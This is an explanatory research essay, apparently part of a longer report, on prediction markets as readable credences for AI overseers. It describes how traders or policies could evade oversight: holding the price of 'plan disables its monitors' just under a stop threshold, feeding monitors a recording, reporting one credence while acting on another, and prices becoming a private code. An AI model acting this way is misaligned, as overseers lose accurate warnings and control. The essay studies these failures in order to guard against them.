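The logical induction criterion doesn't adjust for fines or deletions. If fines or deletions keep prices too low over an endless series of alarming sentences that settle, the market is no longer a logical inductor, just as it wouldn't be under an endless subsidy, so the accuracy theorems don't apply.

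### Bets that overseers refund

Overseers are more likely to act on a worrying price than to punish traders for it. Suppose they cancel deployment whenever the price of "plan 40 causes harm if deployed" reaches 0.20. Nobody then finds out whether the plan would have caused harm, so the obvious arrangement is to refund all the bets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets of this kind in 1999, with a separate market for each action and refunds in the markets for actions the decision maker rejects.

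Refunds change what an informed buyer should do. Suppose the price starts at 0.10 and rises by one cent for every ten shares bought, and the buyer estimates a 30% chance that the plan will cause harm. If the overseers always deployed the plan, the buyer would buy 200 shares at an average of 20 cents and expect a profit of $20. Under the cancellation rule, raising the price to 0.20 earns it nothing because its trades are refunded. If it stops at 0.19, it holds 90 shares bought at an average of 14.5 cents and expects a profit of $13.95. The overseers then see a price of 0.19 and deploy a plan that the buyer thinks has a 30% chance of causing harm.

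A seller can have the same incentive. Suppose the price starts at 0.60 and the last trader's estimate is 0.22. If the trader honestly lowered the price to 0.22, the overseers would cancel the plan and the trader would earn nothing. If it sold another 30 shares, the price would fall to 0.19 and the overseers would deploy the plan. The trader would lose an average of 45 cents on the extra shares but expect to make $71.75 overall. Because trades are refunded when a plan is cancelled, traders earn money only on plans that go ahead. A trader whose estimate is far below the starting price can therefore gain from deployment even if that estimate is above the threshold. But a last trader with an estimate of 0.30 gains from getting the plan deployed only if the price starts below 0.20 or above about 0.40. Between those prices, it does better to leave the plan cancelled.

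In these examples, one trader controls where the price stops. If several buyers have the same information, each can gain by buying another share at 19 cents, and their combined orders push the price to 20 cents. The overseers then rightly cancel the plan. Competition therefore offers some protection, but only when more than one trader knows about the danger. Refunds also let a buyer with a bad estimate push the price for a safe plan over the threshold and get all its money back, unless someone sells enough to bring the price back down before the decision.

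In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a chance of 2/3 and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If it reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because it has not improved the wind forecast. If it also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar and voids the wind market. The trader then expects a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment. Overseers who choose between two plans by comparing prices have the same problem, because a trader with news about one plan can invent a danger in the other without being penalised.

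A logical inductor permits refunded bets even if its designers never add refunds. A trader can buy one share of "plan 40 is deployed and causes harm" and sell 0.3 shares of "plan 40 is deployed". If the overseers cancel the plan, both sentences are false and the pair is worth nothing. If they deploy it, the pair is worth 70 cents with harm and minus 30 cents without. When the first sentence's price is 0.3 times the second's, the pair costs nothing, so it is a refunded bet at odds of 0.30.

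Garrabrant and colleagues define a conditional price as the price of the joint sentence divided by the price of the condition, capped at 1. They prove that it has good properties in the long run but warn that it can be unreliable early on. In their example, a market whose prices don't yet follow the rules for "and" prices a joint sentence at 0.12 and the condition alone at 0.01, which without the cap would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. If the overseers are almost certain to cancel a plan, the price conditional on the plan going ahead is a ratio of two very small numbers, and a small error in either can change it greatly.

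### Honest prices require some risk

Changing the payment rule alone does not solve this if the decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first showing that, in this case, no scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for every trader in a decision market, even for traders that consider only one trade at a time. Chen and colleagues extended this result by identifying when a payment rule can ensure that each trader's expected score is highest only when it reports its own estimates. Such a rule exists if and only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the final prices are.

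To see why the condition is necessary, suppose two traders agree about everything except a plan that the overseers are certain to cancel. No outcome can show which trader's estimate for that plan is better, so any given report has the same expected score for both. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and because their estimates differ, at least one of them loses nothing by misreporting their estimate.

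Chen and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient by dividing an ordinary score by the probability that the decision maker takes the action. If the overseers deploy a plan with probability 0.01, they multiply the score by 100 when they do deploy it. The probability and the multiplier cancel, so the trader expects to earn the same amount whatever the chance of deployment and gains nothing by influencing the decision.

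Suppose a trader with a $1 stake under a quadratic score raises the price of harm from 0.10 to 0.30, its true estimate. In an ordinary market, it gains 32 cents if harm occurs and loses 8 cents otherwise, for an average gain of 4 cents. With a 1% chance of deployment, it gains $32 in 0.3% of cases, loses $8 in 0.7% and gets nothing in the other 99%, so its average gain is still 4 cents.

This honesty requires overseers to sometimes deploy plans they believe are dangerous. If they reject 1,000 plans a year, each with a 30% risk, and run 1% of them anyway, they will cause harm about three times a year. If they instead run one rejected plan in 10,000, they will cause harm about once in 33 years, but the payments will be a hundred times larger. In the $1 example, the most they could owe on a single plan rises from $81 to $8,100. Chen and colleagues prove that this worst-case loss grows without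 limit as the chance of taking some action approaches zero.

Larger payments also conflict with the Budgeter, which stops traders from risking more than they have. A trader with $50 can buy 500 ordinary shares at 10 cents, but only five if every price and payout is a hundred times larger. If its estimate is 0.30 and the price before scaling stays at 0.10, its expected profit falls from $100 on a plan that is certain to go ahead to $1 on a plan with a 1% chance of going ahead. The trader still has an incentive to be honest, but much less power to correct the price.

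The overseers also have to follow through when the random draw selects something with a price of 0.90 for deployment. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that it gives every action some chance of being chosen. In a logical inductor, experience would matter more than trust. If the overseers promised a 1% chance but always backed out, no trader would earn anything for being right about dangerous plans, and the market would stop favouring traders that judge them correctly.

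Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward for a decision maker, who gets honest forecasts only by sometimes not acting on them. They also analyse the alternative of asking a single expert to recommend an action. For a broad class of preferences, a suitable payment can lead the expert to recommend the action the decision maker would most prefer, without any random choices. Overseers who did this would learn whether to deploy a plan, but not the credence behind the recommendation, and the purpose of the market was to give them credences.

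### Warnings that make themselves false

Overseers could avoid refunds by using a plainer sentence, "Plan 40 will disable its monitors." If they stop the plan, the sentence is false and its buyers lose their money. But a high price causes the overseers to stop the plan, which makes the price wrong.

In the extreme case described earlier, every plan would disable its monitors if left to run, and the theory can prove both this and the overseers' rule. The price then approaches the overseers' threshold, t, because traders could otherwise exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result paradox resistance. If the price were clearly below t on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on each of those days and collect a dollar per share. If it were clearly above t on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that turn out to be worthless.

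Real plans vary in risk, so the rest of the argument is a derivation, not part of the theorem. Suppose a fraction r of plans would disable their monitors if left to run, and no trader can tell which ones. A share is worth r on average when the price is below the threshold t, and nothing when the price is at or above t. If r is less than t, the price can settle at r and the overseers let the plans run. If r is greater than t, buying is profitable below t and selling is profitable at t and above, so the price settles at t. A price of 0.20 with a threshold of 0.20 could therefore mean a risk of 0.25 or of 1.

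The fraction of all plans that cause harm also ends up equal to the overseers' threshold, t. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the price ends up so close to t that efficient traders can't predict which side it will fall on. For a price of t to be fair, the alarming sentence must come true in a fraction t of cases. Only a fraction r of the plans that run are harmful, so the overseers must end up letting a fraction t/r of all plans run. With a threshold of 0.20 and a risk of 0.60, they let a third of the plans run, and a fifth of all plans disable their monitors. Rounding the price doesn't help, because overseers who read 0.196 as 0.20 have in effect set the threshold at 0.195, and the price settles there.

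The price keeps more information about the risk when overseers respond to it gradually than when they use a fixed threshold. Suppose they stop each plan with a probability of five times its price, capped at 1. The price p must then equal the risk r multiplied by the chance that the plan runs, so p = r(1 − 5p), which gives p = r/(1 + 5r). The table compares this rule with the fixed threshold, again assuming that traders know the overall risk but can't pick out the dangerous plans.

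| Risk if left to run | Price, threshold of 0.20 | Plans that run | Price, gradual rule | Plans that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.07 | 67% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% | 0.12 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.15 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.17 | 17% |

Under the gradual rule, each price corresponds to a single risk, which overseers can recover as p/(1 − 5p). The rule also leads to less harm in every row, since the price equals the overall rate of harm, but overseers stop a third of the plans whose risk is only 0.10. A steeper rule would reduce harm further, but as in decision markets, overseers who respond more decisively to a price learn less from it, because the prices would be closer together. If the probability of stopping a plan were 50 times the price, risks of 0.30 and 1.00 would have prices of 0.0188 and 0.0196.

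### Predictors that shape events

Overseers can also make a forecast true by responding to it. Suppose they retrain a system whenever the price of "we will retrain this system this month" is 0.50 or higher. A price near 0 or near 1 would then be accurate. Either price satisfies the logical induction criterion, because traders can't profit from a price that turns out to be right. The market may settle on one or the other depending on which traders start with the most money.

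Abram Demski explored this kind of influence in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a forecasting system that seems to have no purpose except accuracy, and the characters gradually notice that its forecasts could change the world because people will act on them. For example, a forecast that stocks will rise can make them rise. Training that rewards only accuracy may also favour forecasts that push events towards predictable outcomes, even terrible ones.

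The quadratic score rewards a predictor for making events more predictable. Even an honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% and about 0.01 when q is 99%. If a predictor's outputs can raise the probability from 50% to 99%, its expected loss falls by 96%, whether or not people want the outcome. Training that ignores the effects of predictions is meant to remove this reward.

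Individual traders can have the opposite incentive, because they profit from surprises that other traders failed to price. In one passage of Demski's story, a market participant bets on an unlikely event and then brings it about. A trader that can do this has a direct reason to keep an alarming sentence cheap until it has finished buying. If "the monitors fail on Tuesday" trades at 2 cents, a dollar buys 50 shares, and a trader that can cause the failure turns that dollar into $50. A trader in a plain logical inductor can only trade, but it could gain some power to cause such events if other parts of the system acted on prices that it could move.

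*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects cases of these effects among people. In the summer of 2014, one forecast of the Ebola epidemic projected 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual count was far lower, but later accounts describe the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped bring about the international response. The warning was useful, though anyone scoring it only against the final count would have marked it as a serious error.

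The essay also quotes an older analysis of election polls. Voters react to a published poll, so a pollster who wants to be right has to publish a number that will still be correct after they have reacted. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such number leaves the winner unchanged. Other such numbers may elect a candidate who would have lost without the poll. A pollster who considers only accuracy has no basis for choosing among them.

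In another case, the manipulation relied on false evidence. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the singer Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. The next day, shares in her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing at 70. Someone who claimed to have started the firm boasted about the poll in a chat room used by PredictIt traders, but the firm denied trying to move the market. The comparable risk in an AI system is that a trader could influence the sensor log the market learns from.

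### Traders that also choose actions

Some proposals would give internal traders that kind of power. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a toy model of a rational agent in which the same traders bet on beliefs, bid for control of actions and vote on values. He draws on ideas from Garrabrant and Demski, and calls the model "super messy and hacky".

Traders in Ngo's model earn money by correctly predicting what the agent will observe, and by taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend this money on bids to control the agent for the next N steps, votes about which actions and states count as valuable, and computation. Traders that do similar computations can save money by merging. New traders arrive over time, roughly in order of simplicity, as they do in logical induction.

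If overseers read the prices in this agent's prediction market, a trader with a plan to carry out can gain by keeping the price of an alarming sentence low. Suppose a trader expects to earn $40 if its plan goes ahead, the true risk is 0.30, and the overseers stop plans when the price reaches 0.20. Holding the price at 0.19 costs the trader an expected 11 cents per share sold, so it can sell about 360 shares and still profit. The developers' subsidised seller eventually ran out of money, but this trader can use the profits from its last plan to pay for more selling. Ngo doesn't discuss overseers reading the prices, so this example goes beyond his model.

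One of Ngo's readers suggested that a trader that could both act and bet would do best by creating chaos that only it could predict. Another argued that the model leads by default to wireheading, in which an agent gains control of its own reward signal and makes the reward easy to get. A trader that became rich could vote for a reward it could always obtain, and use the income to stay rich.

Ngo replied that something like this does happen to people, who may join a cult and then look only for evidence that the cult is right, so a model of rational agents shouldn't rule it out. But he disagreed that it would happen by default. If the rich trader made reward easy to get, other traders would notice and bid up the price of actions, so the rich trader would have to reward something only it could do. Votes could have diminishing returns, so that spending a hundred times as much would buy less than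 a hundred times the influence. The other traders would also keep earning money from predictions. The rich trader could cut off that income by steering the agent into a dark room where nothing happens, but most other traders would vote against this, so it would already need a large share of the wealth.

The critic accepted the point about diminishing returns but not the argument about competition. A trader with most of the money could choose an easy task, outbid everyone else for it, and keep reinvesting the proceeds, even if the others could do the task equally well. The critic thought the only real solutions were forced exploration or an equivalent, such as giving money to other traders at random. Neither Ngo nor the critic tested the model, and this part of their disagreement depends on how unequal the wealth is. Ngo's safeguards rely on rivals with enough money to bid and vote, while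 the critic's scenario begins after those rivals have become too poor to have much influence.

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse a simpler market in which the traders also decide the outcome. Two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a private signal of 0 or 1. Alice trades first, and Bob then trades with some known probability. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the market pays out on the average vote. Alice always casts whichever vote earns her the most. Bob does the same if he has traded, and otherwise votes according to his signal.

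When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice sets the price at her honest expectation of the average vote. When he is likely to trade, they collude without communicating. Under a quadratic score, Alice can lower the price from 0.50 to 0.25, after which Bob lowers it to 0 and both vote 0. Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.25² = 0.0625. She stops at 0.25 because at any lower price, Bob would earn more by voting 1 and moving the price to 0.50. The final price of 0 predicts the votes perfectly but carries no information about Bob's signal.

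The model suggests that a market inside an AI system should exclude some of those who determine the outcome from trading. Overseers who make decisions but never trade have the same role as the honest version of Bob. The model also shows why a good accuracy record is weak evidence when traders control what happens. Prices for "the monitors will fail" could match events perfectly because the traders had coordinated on both.

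Separating the market that holds beliefs from the auction that chooses actions would reduce this risk, but it creates another problem. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* discusses agents that choose actions through an auction designed by Caspar Oesterheld. If a bidder that has bought control of a long plan never has to sell it, a bidder that starts out rich can buy control of long stretches of the future and use the steady income to shut out its rivals. If it does have to sell to a higher bidder, rivals can wait and buy only the plans that turn out well. In the essay's example, an action pays 15 or 5 depending on a coin toss, so it is worth 10 on average. A rival waits for the toss and buys the plan for slightly more than 10 only if it will pay 15. The original bidder now expects only about 7.5, so the agent would choose an action worth 8 instead.

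The essay's tentative remedy is a separate logical induction market used only to produce accurate beliefs. This market would need some link to the auction, or nothing would make its beliefs accurate on the questions that actions depend on. But if the link is too tight, the old problem returns, because the agent avoids actions that the market prices badly, nobody observes what those actions would have done, and the prices never improve.

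## Training an acting policy to match the published credences

Designers could avoid a separate acting policy by letting a market run the whole agent, as Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*. In their simplest design, programs bid at each step for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, keeps any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. At equilibrium, each program has an incentive to bid the total reward it expects from that point on.

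Those bids mix credences with values. If a plan gains 1 unit, a bid of 0.5 could reflect a 5% chance of losing 10 or a 50% chance of losing 1, and an overseer can't tell which. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also concede that searching long lists of programs is less efficient than training a neural network, where gradients guide the search. Developers who want readable credences therefore have a reason to use a market only for beliefs and to train a separate acting policy, probably a neural network.

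The separation also keeps the market's incentives simple. In a discussion of Abram Demski's essay *complete feedback* (2024), one commenter suggested calling a system "purely epistemic" if its updates depend on whether things are true, not on whether they are good. Traders in a logical inductor fit this description because they gain and lose money based on what is true. An acting policy doesn't, because developers train it on reward.

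If the acting policy and the part that publishes credences are trained differently, they can end up with different credences. For example, the published price for "this plan disables its monitors" might be 0.30 while the policy acts on 0.05. The matching loss (q − P)² is meant to close the gap between the policy's credence q and the price P.

### Which number moves

Assume for now that the policy outputs its credence on request and acts on that number. The developers can hold the market fixed and train only the policy, raising its credence from 0.05 to the market's 0.30. This is the safest form of matching, but the policy also learns the market's mistakes. Sentences the market hasn't yet reached are priced at 0, and a policy trained to match those prices would treat the dangers they describe as impossible. Developers should therefore leave out any sentence when both it and its negation are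 priced at 0.

If the developers instead hold the policy fixed and train the market, the price falls to 0.05. The price then matches the credence the policy acts on, but the overseers lose their forecast. Somebody would also have to keep paying to hold the price down, as with the subsidised seller. The commenter on *complete feedback* calls this sort of edit "dicey", because it raises the loss that the system's training is reducing, and training may produce a way around it.

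Developers who only want to know the policy's credence would do better to have the market price a second sentence, such as "the policy's credence that plan 40 disables its monitors is below 0.10". The market can then accurately forecast both the danger and the policy's credence in it.

The third option is to adjust both. The gradient of (q − P)² moves the two numbers towards each other equally, so if the policy and the market learn at the same speed, the numbers meet halfway, at 0.175. The published credence has then fallen by 0.125, although nobody has learned anything new about the plan. If the policy learns four times as fast as the market, the numbers meet at 0.25.

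| What training adjusts | Market's price | Policy's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Only the policy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only the market | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both, at equal speed | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Both, policy four times as fast | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In practice, other training pressures also limit how far each number moves towards the other. Suppose an accuracy score pulls the price towards 0.30 and reward training pulls the policy's credence towards 0.05, both through quadratic penalties with the same weight as the matching loss. Training then settles at a price of about 0.22 and a credence of about 0.13. If the matching loss has ten times the weight, they settle at about 0.18 and 0.17.

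Joint training can also remove a warning. Suppose overseers stop any plan with a market price above 0.10, and for one plan the price is 0.12 while the policy's credence is 0.04. Before training, the overseers would stop the plan and could see that the market and the policy disagreed. If training moves both numbers at equal speed, they meet at 0.08, so the plan goes ahead and the agreement looks reassuring. Overseers can guard against this by saving the prices from before training, but it is simpler to block the gradient from reaching the market.

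### What a policy's choices reveal about its credences

A policy doesn't have to act on the credence it reports. A network could learn to answer 0.30 when developers ask for its credence but use 0.05 when it chooses, and still have zero matching loss. Developers could try to prevent this by inferring q from the policy's choices instead of asking for it.

In the earlier example, an action gains 1 and may cause a harm of 10, so a policy should refuse it when its credence in the harm is above 0.10. Suppose the market's price is 0.05 and the policy refuses anyway. The policy may have a higher credence than the market, or it may share the market's credence and weigh the harm at more than 20, the point where the expected harm (20 × 0.05) equals the gain of 1. The refusal shows only that the policy's credence multiplied by the weight it gives the harm is greater than 1.

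The developers could measure more carefully by adding a bonus to the action and raising it until the policy accepts, but this would only give them the product of the credence and the harm. If the policy switches at a bonus of 0.5, that product is 1.5, which could be a credence of 0.15 in a harm of 10 or a credence of 0.05 in a harm of 30.

Bets may not solve this problem. A bet can pay out in reward that has nothing to do with the harm, but that reward may be worth more in some circumstances than in others. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a wife who privately thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Money may be worth a different amount to her if he recovers, so her bets don't reveal the 10%. If a dollar were worth twice as much to her in that case, she would accept the same small bets as someone with a credence of about 18% who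 valued money equally either way.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that, for a yes-or-no question, any credence strictly between 0 and 1 can explain the same choices, given suitable values for the outcomes. To replace a credence c with another credence d, multiply the value of every outcome in which the harm occurs by c/d, and the value of every other outcome by (1 − c)/(1 − d). The expected value of every bet stays the same, so the choices do too.

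An acting policy could easily have values of this kind. If overseers shut it down after a harm, any reward it wins when a harm occurs may count for little in its training. If that reward counts for an eighth as much as usual, a policy with a credence of 0.30 in harm will bet as though its credence were 0.05.

Researchers can learn more by assuming they already know either the credence or the values. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) treats language models' stated chances of success as their beliefs and examines which contracts they accept. The models applied a threshold fairly consistently, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances they stated. This method can't detect a policy that understates a danger and also appears to give the harm more weight, because the two errors cancel out.

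*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers overseers a more useful test, which doesn't require them to assume the agent has particular values. If a stated credence contains everything the agent knows about an outcome, then seeing the agent's choices shouldn't help anyone predict that outcome better than the credence alone. If it does help, the agent knows more than it has stated. The test does assume that the agent's values depend only on its action and the true outcome.

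The same test works with market prices in place of stated credences. Suppose the market prices 1,000 plans at 0.30 each, and 300 of them disable their monitors when the developers run them all in a sealed test environment. The price was perfectly calibrated. But say the policy approved 600 of the plans, including 30 dangerous ones, and refused 400, including 270 dangerous ones. The risk was 5% among the plans it approved and 67.5% among those it refused, so the policy was using information that the price didn't contain. Forecasting from both the price and the policy's decisions would cut the average squared error from 0.21 to about 0.12.

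Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent uses its stated credence. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would also pass. They add a second test, which checks whether an agent consistently shifts towards actions that suit an outcome as its stated credence in that outcome rises. In four clinical settings, they found that language models' decisions contained information about patients' diagnoses that the models' stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

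Strong models also seem to use similar credences across quite different questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The models answered some questions with probabilities and others with decisions. The researchers then estimated a single hidden degree of belief for each case and used it to predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time.

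Weaker models were less consistent when Smolin and Wilder worded the same decision in different ways, such as a probability threshold of 33%, a rule that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or a bet at 2:1 odds. The models' answers sometimes still followed one hidden number, but they converted it into decisions differently depending on the wording. A matching loss that used only one wording could correct decisions under that wording and leave decisions under the others unchanged.

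In the same experiments, the researchers let a model reason for a while, then questioned separate copies that shared this reasoning, and found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully. A policy's credence could therefore match the market's price when developers ask for it but differ by the time the policy acts.

These results suggest that matching is easier than one would expect from the identification problem alone, at least for capable models. But nobody had trained the models to agree with an outside readout, so the results show only how well their statements match their choices without such training.

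### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers can only test a policy's credences on some sentences, and a policy that matches the published credences on those may not match them elsewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a closely related problem using an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions for which the forecast footage looks good to people. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake could look just as good as one that protects it. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since it has to forecast the footage correctly.

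The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple situations where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly where people can't. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

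The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so they have identical losses. If the people who label the training data make even one mistake, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. When the system detects a theft that people can't, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

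Christiano and colleagues consider several repairs. In one, a person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. A reporter that imitates the people being fooled would then give wrong answers. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a human operator might think of, would pass this training and still miss tricks that no human would think of.

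An acting policy can fail in the same way if developers test its match only on sentences that people can check. Suppose they use 10,000 such sentences, all of which the market prices accurately. A policy that has learned to look up the price will have the same matching loss as one that has learned to estimate what a well-informed person would believe. Now suppose the system considers a plan that feeds the monitors a recording. For the sentence "the monitors are showing a recording", the first policy gives the market's price of 0.40, while the second gives 0.02, which is what a person who saw the sensor log would say.

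A market offers some protection that the diamond vault lacks. The training target is a price, not a human label, so developers can compute the matching loss even for sentences that nobody can check. Including those sentences in training would penalise a policy that imitates people. A preference for simple policies should also help, because looking up a price is about as simple as a rule can be. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the 2021 report, explains why the same preference could backfire in the vault. If the predictor represents the diamond atom by atom, translating its calculations into human terms could be more complicated than imitating a human.

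However, this protection covers only the credences the policy reports. A policy that looks up the price whenever developers ask for a credence, but uses its own estimate when it acts, has zero matching loss on every sentence. The loss therefore doesn't favor a policy that uses the price for both reporting and acting.

The market itself can also introduce imitation of human judgment. If people settle the claim "the monitors were disabled" by looking at the log, traders earn money by predicting what those people will decide. The price then approaches the probability that people will judge the monitors to have been disabled. A policy whose words and actions matched this price perfectly would still act on what people would believe, rather than on whether the monitors were disabled.

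Demski treats the human simulator as one example of a wider problem. When trainers can give feedback on only some of a system's beliefs, some bad hypotheses will fit all the feedback. Demski suggests that trainers of a market should be able to insert any trader, including one that cancels out another by taking the opposite side of its trades. But if a separate policy chooses the actions, trainers could correct every price this way and still have no direct control over how the policy uses the prices.

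### The 2026 formalisation

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows showing what influences what. Each variable is a fact about the world, a decision by the agent, or a score that its training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it, and their training score can't depend on it directly.

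The formalism distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which people often conflate. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's world model, given its observations. For example, if a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, the referee's answer is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations suffice to identify the right answer.

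Rewarding true answers may not produce honesty, because an evaluator has to decide which answers are true, and evaluators have latent variables of their own. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider most likely. It generalises the human simulator to any process that scores answers.

Two theorems describe when training produces an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally under all changes in its environment is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the training method doesn't favour some agents over others that perform equally well. The second theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen, but it means that no method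 that judges agents only by their behaviour can guarantee avoiding a simulator.

When the theorems are applied to a matching loss, the market takes the role of the evaluator. A policy that simulates the market by reporting its prices does exactly what the developers asked for, but it would be dishonest, in the paper's sense, wherever its own model favoured a different answer. The policy's reported credences can therefore match the market's perfectly while it holds other beliefs and acts on them.

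The definitions are also too coarse for the example of 0.30 and 0.05, because Friedl and colleagues model agents that state a single value and not a probability. "No harm" is the honest answer at either credence in a harm, but a policy facing a harm of 10 and a gain of 1 should refuse at 0.30 and go ahead at 0.05. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent use the same set of variables. This assumption suits a market whose sentences are in a shared formal language better than it suits a neural network that has learned its own concepts.

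For a policy that acts, the more important assumption is that the agent's answer affects nothing except its score. Both the theorem about honesty and truthfulness coinciding and the theorem about predictable mistakes require this. An acting policy violates the assumption because it changes the world, including the sensor log that settles the market's sentences. Extending the theorems to such a policy is reasonable, but nobody has proved that they carry over in full.

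Friedl and colleagues contrast eliciting latent knowledge with designing scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for revealing its credence. A scoring rule works as long as the rewards continue, but eliciting latent knowledge requires training that leaves an agent honest after they stop. Developers who use a matching loss also need training whose effect lasts, because they compute the loss during training and then deploy the policy without it.

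### A policy that can't act without the prices

Matching is most convincing when the architecture forces the policy to compute its actions from the published credences. In the simplest version, the developers write the choice rule by hand. For each plan, the rule takes the published credence P in "this plan would disable its monitors if left to run" and computes a score of 1 − 10P. It then runs the highest-scoring plan if that score is positive. A plan with a credence of 0.05 scores 0.5 and can run, while a plan with a credence of 0.30 scores −2 and can't. The rule has no separate credence that could differ from the published one, so a matching loss would have nothing to penalise.

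Most tasks need a policy that can learn, and such a policy has more room to form its own beliefs. To limit this, the architecture would have to restrict what the policy sees. The policy couldn't have access to the sensor data or the text of the plans, because it could estimate the danger from either. Instead, another component would write the plans, and the policy would receive a numbered list of options with their prices. It also couldn't keep a memory of earlier decisions, or it might learn to give some prices less weight.

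How developers train the component that writes the plans also matters. If they reward it for the number of its plans that the policy accepts, they reward it for finding plans whose dangers the market underprices. This puts selection pressure back on the prices, even though nobody has penalised them.

Enforcing the credence would achieve very little unless the developers also set the policy's values. Suppose the market's credence that a plan will cause the harm is 0.40. A policy that learned to value the harm at 2 instead of 10 would run the plan, since its expected value would be 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.2. It would use the market's credence in its calculation but choose as if it valued the harm at 10 and had a credence of 0.08.

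The policy's reward must not be able to alter the market either. If its gradients reached the prices, training could turn the prices into a private code between the market and the policy. Smolin and Wilder note that a single number can in principle encode any behaviour if the rule for interpreting it is flexible enough. Even 50 prices rounded to two decimal places can carry more than 300 bits, enough to hold plenty of information unrelated to the sentences they belong to.

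It also matters which sentences the policy reads prices for. The commenter on *complete feedback* imagines a component that reads some of the market's prices and acts on them. Over time, the market would learn to treat those prices as forecasts of the resulting actions. A price for "the system will run plan 40" could then become self-fulfilling, like the earlier forecast of retraining, and evidence couldn't correct it. The policy should therefore read prices for what a plan would do if it ran, not for whether it will run.

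Developers can check some of this by intervening on the published credences. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains one proposal in the 2021 report by comparing it to testing a translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese. A translator who answers just as fluently was probably never translating. Similarly, developers could raise the published credence that a plan will cause harm from 0.05 to 0.30 in a sealed test environment and see whether the policy stops the plan. If the policy carries on, it isn't using the published credence. If it stops, the credence has some influence, but the policy may have other beliefs too, so developers should also check whether its choices predict harm among plans with the same published credence.

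A strict architecture, in which the policy sees only the prices, sacrifices some performance. Such a policy must refuse all 1,000 plans priced at 0.30, so it gains nothing from them. The policy with its own information approved 600 of them and caused 30 harms, for a total of 600 − 10 × 30 = 300 units. Developers who measure performance would notice the missing 300 units and be tempted to let the policy see the plans again. They could recover the same gain without weakening the architecture by giving the traders the policy's information, so that the prices separate into 0.05 for those 600 plans and 0.675 for the other 400. But the market would then have to judge plans as well as the policy did, and nobody knows how to make a logical inductor do that with a practical amount of computation.

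## Experiments on manipulated prices in markets of people and learning programs

According to the theorems, a false price recovers if other traders can profit by correcting it and have enough money to do so. Economists have tested similar predictions in markets of people, either by paying some traders to distort a price or by distorting it themselves. More recently, they have studied simulated markets of learning programs.

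### Manipulators whose aim was known

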